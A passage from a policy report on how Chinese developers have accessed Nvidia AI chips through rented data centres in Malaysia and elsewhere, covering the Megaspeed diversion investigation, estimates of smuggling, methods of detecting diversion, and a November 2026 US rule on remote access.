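Quarterly approvals averaged nearly RM48 billion in the first half of the year. They had therefore slowed before Washington changed its rules in November, although a few very large projects can distort a single quarter's total.

### How the rentals worked before November 2026

In the rental route, a cloud company with no Chinese parent, often one founded in Singapore or Malaysia, ordered servers with Nvidia chips and installed them in a Malaysian data centre. BIS did not enforce a licence requirement for such a buyer. A Chinese developer then rented the chips, directly or through a foreign subsidiary. Its engineers could log in from elsewhere, send over their data, train a model and copy it back to China while the chips stayed in Malaysia.

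Nvidia and most commentators treated these rentals as lawful because the US rules controlled shipments of chips. TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* explains that the rules did not necessarily restrict which customers could use those chips through a foreign cloud. Separate restrictions apply to blacklisted companies and military users, but ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok and the best-documented tenant, was on neither the Entity List nor the list of military end users, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*.

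Nvidia, which profits from the sales, argued that the rules allowed such clouds "by design", and BIS acted as though it agreed. BIS's guidance of May 2026 did not restrict rentals from locally owned companies, and when the agency decided to restrict them in November, it wrote a new rule. Until then, a company planning a data centre that would last 15 years was relying on BIS not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, and BIS could have changed that policy at any time.

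By renting in Malaysia, Chinese developers could use better chips than they could buy for use at home. Washington relaxed its export rules in January 2026, but not for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as The Decoder noted. In February the United States was willing to let ByteDance buy the older H200, but Nvidia had not accepted the proposed conditions on its use, Tanna and Christy reported for Reuters. In Malaysia, ByteDance could rent Blackwell chips with more than twice the H200's processing performance, without US licence conditions.

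### The contracts on record

The largest known contract involves Aolani, a cloud company founded in Singapore in 2023. It had been leasing H100s in Malaysia to ByteDance since February 2025. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the two companies planned a much larger cluster of about 500 Nvidia systems:

500 systems × 72 chips = 36,000 B200s

36,000 × 2.3 ≈ 83,000 H100-equivalents

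That equals about 4% of the compute in China at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figures, and between a fifth and a half of Huawei's expected production for all of 2026. ByteDance planned to use the chips for AI research and development outside China and to serve its customers around the world. Serving customers would mostly benefit its business, but the research would advance Chinese AI wherever the engineers worked.

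Aolani may own this cluster without fully controlling it. The company had about $100 million worth of hardware at the time, and the new systems would cost more than $2.5 billion. Tom's Hardware notes that it was unclear who was paying. If ByteDance's contract or advance payments financed the purchase, Aolani would legally own the chips but depend on one customer to pay for them.

It is also uncertain how much of the cluster exists. Aolani (2026) announced an agreement with Nvidia in September for 22,000 more chips, to be installed in Malaysia and the Philippines in early 2027. These would bring its total to more than 48,000, so its earlier projects account for about 26,000. That is 10,000 fewer than the ByteDance cluster alone was supposed to contain. The cluster may have shrunk or fallen behind schedule, or Aolani may count its chips differently.

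Xinhua's *Singapore firm plans for up to 500MW AI data center capacity* (2026) reports that in October Aolani signed letters of intent for up to 500 megawatts of capacity in Malaysia, starting in the second half of 2027, compared with about 80 megawatts committed in 2026. At the power use per chip in Humain's plan, 500 megawatts would power about 150,000 Vera Rubin chips. Letters of intent are usually not binding. Aolani said the sites would serve global hyperscalers, AI companies and local customers, but did not name ByteDance.

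Chinese companies have also arranged to use chips in data centres outside Malaysia. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that INF Tech, an AI company based in Shanghai, had arranged to use about 2,300 Blackwell chips that the telecoms company Indosat bought for a data centre in Jakarta. Morales (2026), in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*, reports that a ByteDance subsidiary registered in Singapore rents computing power in Norway from the British cloud company Nscale. The subsidiary provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

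| Chinese user | Chips | Location | Supplier | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | H100s, number undisclosed | Malaysia | Aolani | Leasing began in February 2025 |
| ByteDance | About 36,000 B200s | Malaysia | Aolani | Planned in March 2026; completion unconfirmed |
| ByteDance | Over 7,000 B200s | Indonesia | Undisclosed | Under consideration in March 2026 |
| ByteDance, through a Singapore subsidiary | Over 2,000 B200s | Norway | Nscale | Contract disclosed in September 2026 |
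| INF Tech | About 2,300 Blackwell chips | Indonesia | Indosat | Reported in November 2025 |

The Norwegian contract matters for policy because Norway is a close American ally that the Diffusion Rule placed in its top tier. A control limited to Southeast Asia would not cover contracts like it.

### How much of the capacity is Chinese

The most direct estimate comes from an unnamed, Shanghai-based former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project. He told Mustaffa that operators in Southeast Asia may have reserved large amounts of electricity for future AI demand, half of it for Chinese clients, and that up to half of the region's signed future capacity might never be built under the new US rules. One person's impression of electricity contracts is weak evidence about plans and almost no evidence about who uses the chips already running.

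ByteDance's cluster of 36,000 chips would need about 83 megawatts at 2.3 kilowatts per chip, or 8–10% of Malaysia's operating data-centre capacity at the end of 2025. Its share of AI capacity would be higher, since ordinary servers use much of the total. If the companies completed the cluster, ByteDance alone could account for a substantial part of Malaysia's AI compute, and other Chinese tenants would add to the Chinese share.

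Focus Malaysia's *US AI chip curbs cloud data centre boom, but Malaysia holds firm* cites an industry estimate that suppliers may have exported hundreds of thousands of advanced chips while the rules for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries were unclear. Some of these chips may be in Malaysia, but the estimate gives no breakdown by country or buyer.

American companies are at least as important to the country's growth. Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle have invested $23.3 billion in Malaysian data centres, according to the law firm Mallesons. Microsoft bought about 370 acres in Johor between 2023 and 2025. *CSPs expand Malaysia AI server hubs as Southeast Asia grows* (Lee, September 2026) reported that Microsoft and Google were driving the next wave of AI capacity. Analysts quoted by Focus Malaysia expected the main construction companies to withstand a fall in Chinese demand because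 most of their large clients were not Chinese.

The United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about RM60 billion of approved investment, while China and Singapore had about RM38 billion each. These figures must include investment outside data centres, because they add up to more than the RM123.5 billion approved for all data-centre and cloud projects. Some of Singapore's total may be Chinese, since Chinese companies can invest through Singaporean subsidiaries. Even so, the figures make it unlikely that Chinese tenants dominate the whole industry.

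### Malaysia's rules on AI chips

Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American high-performance chips or ship them through the country. The measure is aimed at smuggling. It did not stop companies from importing chips and using them in Malaysia, and Reuters noted at the time that even Chinese data centres had some room to do so under Malaysian law. A rental to ByteDance did not require this permit because the chips stayed in Malaysia.

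Malaysia introduced the permits while negotiating a trade agreement with the United States, which the two governments reached in October 2025. Despite the agreement, Washington introduced licence requirements in November 2026 for chip exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026). Johari then asked American officials to clarify the requirements, particularly those for data centres that serve other companies.

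The Malaysian government is also considering a law that would let it monitor data centres and their use of advanced chips. Under the plan Johari outlined on 12 November, companies planning to build a data centre would disclose its location, its operator and the number of AI chips they would bring in (*Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, published by AsiaOne in 2026). This would give Malaysia a register of AI compute, which few governments have. His list did not include customers, though a later draft could add them. Without that requirement, a company could report every chip accurately and not reveal that a Chinese developer was renting all of them.

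Johari's comments on the same day suggest that existing law covers little. He was asked about Speedmatrix, an affiliate of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips. He said he could not see which law the government would use against a company that bought chips for its own data centres. He said companies should import restricted chips for domestic use and not re-export them. Washington is also concerned about who uses the chips while they are in Malaysia.

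Malaysia has commercial reasons to keep both Chinese and American tenants. AMRO estimates that Malaysia keeps only about 30% of the value added from building a data centre, because companies import most of the equipment. Once the centre is running, Malaysia keeps about 70% of the value added from its operating costs, mostly through rent and utility bills, which both groups of tenants pay. Malaysia is also China's largest trading partner in Southeast Asia, and the two governments promised closer cooperation on AI in April 2025.

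Hosting both sides has become riskier, however. Chai argues in *Behind Malaysia's Data Centre Boom* (2026) that data centres have changed from prized foreign investments into "risk assets", because a scandal over smuggled chips could lead to trade penalties. The government may therefore move closer to Washington's position, even if it does not want to side with the United States.

### Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore

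Malaysia had more than two-thirds of the data-centre capacity under construction in Southeast Asia's five main growth markets in 2025, according to the consultancy DC Byte. Thailand may be catching up. In 2026 it approved a TikTok project to add servers there at a total cost of 842 billion baht ($24.8 billion), according to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026). The project is worth about four-fifths as much as all the data-centre and cloud investment Malaysia approved in nine months. TikTok's parent is Chinese, so TikTok would need a US licence to buy advanced American chips for its own servers. It might instead fill the Thai sites with ordinary servers or Chinese chips, or rent American chips from another company. The cloud divisions of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent also offer AI services from Thailand.

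Indonesia's known AI clusters are much smaller than Malaysia's. The chips reportedly available to INF Tech and those that ByteDance considered renting total about 9,300, roughly a quarter of the number in the planned ByteDance cluster in Malaysia. AMRO partly attributes Indonesia's difficulty in attracting data centres to complicated approvals and delayed tax exemptions. Indonesia still gives Chinese developers a second place to rent if Malaysia becomes more restrictive, as long as American chips can get there.

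Singapore has little room for new data centres, but it is the corporate hub of the regional trade in compute. Aolani was founded there, and ByteDance rents chips in Norway through a Singaporean subsidiary. DayOne, which runs a large campus in Johor, is also headquartered there. Singapore's courts and regulators therefore have authority over companies whose chips are in other countries. Its government signed both the Pax Silica declaration and the San Francisco Declaration on the misuse of AI technology, which makes Singapore a more committed partner for the United States than Malaysia is.

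### Who controls the chips in Malaysia

The five tests give different results for different kinds of tenant. Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese cloud company with its own sites, is a third case alongside ByteDance, which rents, and the American hyperscalers. It opened its sixth data centre in Malaysia, and its third in Johor, in November 2026 and is trying to replace foreign AI chips, according to ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026).

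| Test | ByteDance's rented cluster | An American hyperscaler's site | Alibaba Cloud's sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where are the chips? | Malaysia | Malaysia | Malaysia |
| Who owns them? | Aolani | Usually the hyperscaler | Probably Alibaba |
| Who operates them? | Aolani | The hyperscaler | Alibaba |
| Who uses them? | ByteDance | The hyperscaler and its customers | Alibaba and its customers |
| Who can cut them off? | Aolani or Malaysia; Washington through pressure on Aolani and its suppliers | The hyperscaler, under US law, or Malaysia | Alibaba or Malaysia |

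The ByteDance cluster counts towards China's compute for as long as ByteDance uses it, even though no Chinese company owns or operates the chips. The sites owned by Microsoft and Google mostly count towards the American side, but their cloud customers could include Chinese developers. Alibaba's sites would serve China whatever chips they contain, but they probably add less advanced compute per megawatt because Alibaba cannot easily buy Nvidia's best chips.

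DayOne was the international business of GDS, one of China's largest data-centre operators, until GDS reduced its stake and made the company independent in January 2025. A Johor official linked such rebranding by Chinese firms to trade tensions, while DayOne's chief executive said the separation had always been planned. For the two-bloc model, the change of ownership matters less than the leases, because a landlord may own the building and control its electricity without owning the servers inside. If a Chinese developer still has the servers, the use of the compute stays the same even if the landlord has fewer Chinese shareholders.

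China could easily lose access to the rented chips in a confrontation. Aolani depends on Nvidia for future supplies and could close ByteDance's account within minutes, while Beijing has no direct authority over a company in Singapore or a data centre in Johor. ByteDance would keep any model it had already copied elsewhere, but could not train new ones there. Aolani could then rent the chips to an American laboratory, unless the Malaysian government objected or the contract with ByteDance prevented it.

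## Megaspeed: the alleged diversion of Nvidia chips through Southeast Asia

Megaspeed International, a cloud company based in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for data centres in Malaysia and neighbouring countries. US authorities are investigating whether it broke export rules. Reports about Megaspeed often mix two claims. One is that chips were physically moved to China, which would have required a US licence. The other is that Alibaba used chips that stayed in Southeast Asia, as ByteDance did through lawful rentals. The public evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

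### What Megaspeed bought

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed in 2023. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Nvidia approved the company within four days and that Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls* says that the business had split off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state.

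That origin matters because, since November 2023, a company with a Chinese parent has needed a US licence to buy advanced chips anywhere. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) reports that US investigators were asking whether Megaspeed had sent chips to China without licences and whether it was Chinese in practice despite its Singapore registration. If it was Chinese in practice, its purchases could have been illegal even if every chip stayed in Malaysia.

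The best evidence of what arrived comes from customs records. Thairath Online relays Bloomberg's count of Malaysian and Indonesian imports from 2023 to November 2025, which found about 136,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $4.6 billion. More than half were Blackwell chips. If half had the power of a B200 and the rest that of an H100, the total would be:

68,000 × 2.3 + 68,000 × 1 ≈ 224,000 H100-equivalents

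That is about 11% of the compute in China at the end of 2025, and nearly three times the size of the cluster that ByteDance planned to rent from Aolani.

A larger figure, $13.3 billion, comes from internal documents that Reuters reviewed, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The 110 entries, from 2024 and 2025, include deposits, loans, contract amendments and overlapping transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), so the figure is not a total for purchases. Reuters could not establish which deals the parties completed or whether they obtained any US licences they needed.

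### Alibaba's contracts and the Johor data centre

The records list Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, as a customer for computing services. Two entries from March 2025 show refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440. Both amend an agreement that runs until March 2028. The records as reported do not give the full price, but deposits of about $3.45 million per system suggest that each system is a rack of 72 chips rather than a single server. If so, and if the two entries do not overlap, they could cover about 76,000 chips.

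Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ordered much of its hardware from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker. Aivres has ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese server maker that Washington blacklisted in 2023. The quantities in two of these orders match quantities in Apex's agreements:

| Speedmatrix's order from Aivres | Apex's agreement for computing services |
|---|---|
| 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million | 2,248 computing modules for $445 million |
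| 249 GB300 modules for $804 million, plus $136 million of components | 44,820 petaflops of capacity for $1.1 billion |

A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second, and a GB300 chip performs about 2.5 petaflops on 16-bit numbers. If each GB300 module is a rack of 72 chips:

249 modules × 72 chips × 2.5 petaflops = 44,820 petaflops

The exact match makes it likely that Speedmatrix ordered those machines to serve Apex, but it doesn't prove that they arrived or that Alibaba's engineers used them. AsiaOne notes that the documents neither identify the end users nor show hardware reaching China.

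Alibaba's subsidiary Apex also had a claim on some of Speedmatrix's equipment. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) cites corporate records of a June 2024 agreement in which Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security. The agreement was still active on 11 November 2026. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to profit from a fall in Nvidia's share price, had alleged in May that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. The pledge and the deposits in the records give some support to that account. A customer's advance payment raises the question of whether Megaspeed was buying chips on Alibaba's behalf, but it is not evidence of smuggling.

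The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor owned by the Malaysian conglomerate YTL (Tan, *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms*, 2026). The internal records list a May 2025 agreement with a YTL company for 96 megawatts over seven years, enough for about 42,000 B300s at the power use per chip in Humain's plan. YTL Power denied helping China obtain Nvidia chips and said it complied with Malaysian law and US trade controls (SoyaCincau, *YTL Power denies helping China obtain Nvidia GPUs*, 2026). Alibaba did not answer Reuters' questions about the records.

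If the New York Times is right, the Johor chips added to the computing power available to China without leaving Malaysia. Whether anyone broke US law would then depend on how Megaspeed acquired the chips and for whom.

### The Blackwell chips in Shanghai

The evidence that chips physically reached China concerns far fewer machines. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) describes the loan documents behind the report. Shanghai Shuoyao pledged equipment including a GB300 rack, identified by serial number, for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). Shanghai Kezhan, which has a parent company in Tokyo, described a GB200 server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

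Shipping Blackwell chips to China without a US licence has always been illegal, but these documents do not show that Megaspeed supplied the chips. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack to the server maker Gigabyte. Speedmatrix's recorded GB300 order, however, was with Aivres. Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (中财网, 2026) adds that some of the site's hardware had changed hands several times and that it remains unclear how it got there. Megaspeed denied wrongdoing, and Nvidia said all its transactions had complied with the laws in force at the time.

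One rack holds 72 chips, about 0.05% of Megaspeed's recorded imports. There may be more hardware in Shanghai than the filings list. The GB300 loan was more than four times the $3.2 million that Speedmatrix agreed to pay per module, so either the collateral included other equipment or the lender valued the rack far above its price in Malaysia.

### The investigations

The US Commerce and Justice departments gave the official American account in a joint statement on 17 November 2026. According to the Department of Justice (2026), Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The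 statement refers to "any criminal conduct that may have occurred" and announces no charges.

Speedmatrix's $804 million GB300 order from Aivres is dated July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. It is unclear whether Aivres delivered those machines or whether Nvidia's ban applied to other companies' servers. Nvidia now says it is completing checks on Aivres and does not plan to sell to the company.

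The handling of the American case is in dispute. On 9 November 2026 the New York Times reported that Commerce had halted its inquiry in 2025 and passed it to the Justice Department after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators and cited the approval of a senior Commerce official. *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* (黃, 2026) relays that report and the department's reply that the official had not told investigators to share information with Nvidia or interfered in the case. EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026) gives the more routine explanation that the Justice Department asked for the pause. Both accounts could be partly true, since prosecutors often ask other agencies to stand aside during a criminal case.

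Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed over suspected breaches of domestic law, according to Cryptorank's *Nvidia client Megaspeed investigated in Singapore for export violations*. A year later the Singaporean authorities complained that they had "received limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts. Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, also reports that Malaysia changed its position. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 10 November that Speedmatrix was not under investigation, because the government had no credible evidence or foreign request. Three days later his ministry denied having cleared the company and said it was checking whether any of the chips brought into Malaysia had been re-exported.

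Megaspeed says it complied with all applicable laws, including US export controls. It told the Associated Press that Alice Huang had left on 30 August 2025 and that it had hired outside lawyers for an internal investigation.

### Nvidia's management and the inquiries in Congress

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after acknowledging an affair with Alice Huang. American authorities thought she might have been a Chinese spy, according to The Information's *Everything That Led to Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Return*. Other reports alleged that she had helped arrange chip smuggling to China. Reuters could not verify those reports or her alleged links to the Chinese government, and Beijing called the accusations groundless.

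Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated Jensen Huang 11 days later. In a statement quoted in *NVIDIA Board Reinstates Jensen Huang* (Tsai, 2026), the board said it was satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, saw no national security risk in his return. That judgement does not settle whether Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed were lawful. A committee of independent directors is still investigating the reported foreign intelligence effort against him, and a second new committee oversees export compliance.

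The House Select Committee on China opened an investigation into Nvidia's sales to China and Southeast Asia in April 2025, according to The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. In November 2026 senior House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide records by 1 December on Nvidia's contact with investigators and on the transfer of the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell also challenged the Commerce Department's handling of the case. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the congressional investigations. Its sales to Megaspeed remain the subject of allegations, but the joint statement did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

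### The blacklisting of seven companies

BIS filed a rule on 23 November 2026 (24 November in Asia) that added Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List. The rule's official publication date was 25 November. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason given as "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. BIS can make this finding of risk without proving that any diversion took place.

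| Company | Listed under | Connection |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed International | Singapore | Parent company |
| Apex Enterprise Solutions | Singapore | Alibaba subsidiary |
| Swiftdata | Singapore | Not explained in public reports of the listing |
| Speedmatrix | Malaysia | Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary |
| MSFusion | Malaysia | Not explained in public reports of the listing |
| PT Megaspeed International | Malaysia | Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary |
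| Megaspeed (Thailand) | Thailand | Megaspeed's Thai company |

Sellers now need a licence to supply these companies with any item covered by US export rules, and BIS will deny licence applications by default. Alibaba disputed Apex's listing and said the subsidiary had never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

The listing restricts new supplies but does not stop the use of chips already installed, which data centre landlords can act on more directly. Malaysia's investment agency said it would advise data centre operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services. On 3 December Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that DayOne had ended its relationship with Speedmatrix. Another operator, Bridge Data Centres, had already terminated a Megaspeed contract and given its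 68.4 megawatts to the cloud company Zenplayer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. Ending a lease takes compute away from its user but also gives the owner a reason to move the chips, so investigators need to know where the chips go.

### How much smuggling there is

Prosecutors have brought charges in other cases. The joint statement lists 17 defendants in six investigations under the Trump administration, over the alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced an indictment in March against Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun, who are accused of conspiring to divert American-assembled AI servers to China. Prosecutors still have to prove the charges in court.

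In a separate case in early 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* says the alleged offences involved more than $390 million. The servers had gone to Malaysia, and Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) reports that Singapore's law minister did not know whether they had stayed there.

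Court cases reveal only the smuggling that investigators have found, so estimates of the total rely on indirect evidence. Epoch AI's April 2026 range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents covers all smuggling through 2025. Spread evenly over the period since the first controls in October 2022, it gives:

290,000 ÷ 3.25 years ≈ 90,000 a year

660,000 ÷ 3.25 years ≈ 200,000 a year

1,600,000 ÷ 3.25 years ≈ 490,000 a year

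The middle line uses Epoch AI's median. The true annual figures probably varied widely as the rules and the available chips changed. In an older estimate, published in 2025, CNAS put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. This estimate counts chips of any power, so it cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's figures.

Speedmatrix's H100 orders cost about $245,000 per server, or $31,000 per chip if each server holds the usual eight. At that price, the hardware in Epoch AI's median estimate would be worth about $20 billion. The American charges cover "billions", so they may account for only a modest part of the trade.

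Megaspeed's imports equal about a third of Epoch AI's median smuggling estimate, but if the chips stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia, none of them belong in the smuggling total. Counting the same chips as both smuggled and rented would also overstate China's compute.

### How authorities detect diversion

Inspectors can visit a data centre and compare its servers' serial numbers with sales records. BIS calls this an end-use check and carried one out at Megaspeed in June 2025. A check shows only where the machines are on that day, so it needs repeating, and foreign inspectors usually need the host government's cooperation. Nvidia also does its own checks, and in December 2025 it said it had found no evidence that Megaspeed had diverted chips.

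Customs data can show where an inspection is needed. Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with its known data centres and found more chips than those sites appeared to be running. As a rough estimate, 136,000 chips at 2.3 kilowatts each would need about 310 megawatts, although the older chips among them would use less. Megaspeed's contracts with YTL and Bridge covered about 164 megawatts in total, and it had other leases of undisclosed size. A gap between imports and known capacity is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove smuggling, because the chips may be in storage, waiting for a building or running at an unknown site. Malaysia's export permits, required since July 2025, should give its customs service a record of the chips that leave lawfully.

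Financial records provide another check, since lenders want to know exactly what they can seize. The Shanghai hardware came to light through loan filings.

Location verification would build a more regular check into the chips. A chip would answer a coded message from a trusted server nearby, and the server would time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay sets a maximum distance:

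Maximum distance = 200 kilometres × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds would prove that the chip was no more than 500 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least about 38 milliseconds to reply to a Singapore server over fibre. The check would not need to reveal what the chip was computing.

The Chip Security Act would make such checks compulsory. The version Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Exporters would also have to report credible information that a chip had been diverted. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. Smugglers have no reason to install it, though it can help honest operators keep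 track of their equipment.

None of these location checks would identify a remote user. If Alibaba rented chips in Johor, the chips would still pass an inspection, match their customs records and respond to a Singapore server on time. An authority would need the cloud company's customer records to detect that use. Teoh reports that Malaysia does not require data centres to disclose their end users, although industry estimates suggest that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia requires its cloud partners to provide some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49% of their services, but this relies on a company with an interest in selling chips to police how its buyers use them.

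## The November 2026 rule on remote access

Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS introduced this requirement in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which also ended licence-free exports to most buyers in Malaysia and four other countries. The requirement covers rentals like ByteDance's in Malaysia because it adds a test of who uses the chips to the earlier controls, which depended mainly on who received them.

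The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses "super intelligence", or SI, for what almost everyone else calls AI. It says an executive order changed the term. An "advanced SI semiconductor" is therefore an AI chip such as the H100.

### Who wrote the rule

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the National Security Council and the Treasury Department wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. BIS normally writes its own regulations. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write. BIS will still have to interpret the text and decide the licence applications.

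BIS filed the rule on 16 November, four days after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia and while Congress was questioning the Commerce Department about Megaspeed. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics. But The Information's *Trump Administration Working on AI Rule to Curb China's Remote Access* had already reported that officials were working on the idea, so the scandal probably influenced the timing more than the content.

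The rule is "interim final", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that agencies often reserve this procedure for emergencies. Comments are open until 19 January 2027, and BIS does not appear to have amended the rule as of early December.

### The licence for data centres with Chinese customers

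The main requirement covers chips bound for a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. A company counts as Chinese if its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters is in China, so ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary counts. The data centre can be anywhere outside the United States, so the same limit applies in Norway as in Johor.

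For H100s, the limit works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 per H100 ≈ 760 chips

Newer chips reach the threshold sooner. The GB300 is especially fast on 4-bit numbers, and the rules rate a chip at whichever bit length gives the highest TPP, so the GB300's rating is nearly four times the H100's.

| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to reach 12 million TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
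| B200 | 36,000 | 333 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 200 |
| Vera Rubin, from Nvidia's announced speeds | 140,000–200,000 | 60–86 |

Two hundred GB300s fill fewer than three racks. A single rack of 72 Vera Rubin chips would come close to the limit or exceed it, depending on which of Nvidia's two 4-bit speeds BIS uses. Like the country caps in the Diffusion Rule, the limit allows fewer chips with each new generation unless BIS raises it.

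All the Chinese rentals with known chip counts are far above the limit. The cluster ByteDance planned in Malaysia would have about 1.3 billion TPP, or 108 times the limit. ByteDance's contract in Norway covers at least six times the limit.

An operator cannot avoid the requirement simply by splitting a customer's chips between two buildings. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the computing power of "linked data centres", sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. If an operator ran 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta as one system for a Chinese customer, the total would be 12.6 million TPP and the requirement would apply.

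The requirement also covers changes of use after export. Suppose a Malaysian company bought 2,000 H100s in 2025 for local customers and wants to rent them all to a Chinese developer in 2027. The company would need a licence even though no chip would move. This would be true even if it had bought the chips second-hand and taken no part in the original export. BIS can require this because US export law treats a new use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. Without this provision, an operator could import chips for one customer and switch to another the next day.

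A seller needs the licence if it has "knowledge" that the data centre will serve Chinese customers above the limit. Under US export rules, knowledge includes awareness that this is highly probable, and investigators can infer knowledge from a deliberate failure to ask. BIS expects chip sellers and data centres to investigate their customers thoroughly, including any indirect Chinese ownership or control. A seller that made proper checks but was deceived would have a defence.

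Companies also lose an exemption that normally applies to foreign products with only a small share of American content, so they cannot avoid the requirement by building a controlled American chip into a foreign-made server.

The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems," the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which videos a social network plays next. BIS considers them less of a security threat than advanced AI models. The exemption could be valuable to ByteDance, since recommending videos is central to TikTok. It will also be hard to police because the same chips can be used to train language models. An operator would have to rely on its customer's word or monitor jobs closely enough to tell the two uses apart.

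Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the limit have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat matters much less to an operator that already has all the chips it wants than to one that plans to keep buying American chips.

BIS will consider these applications case by case, so the rule does not ban Chinese rentals. In January 2026 BIS kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies that buy chips in third countries. If that policy still applies, a Chinese developer has a better chance of renting a cluster in Malaysia than of buying one.

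### Licences for five countries

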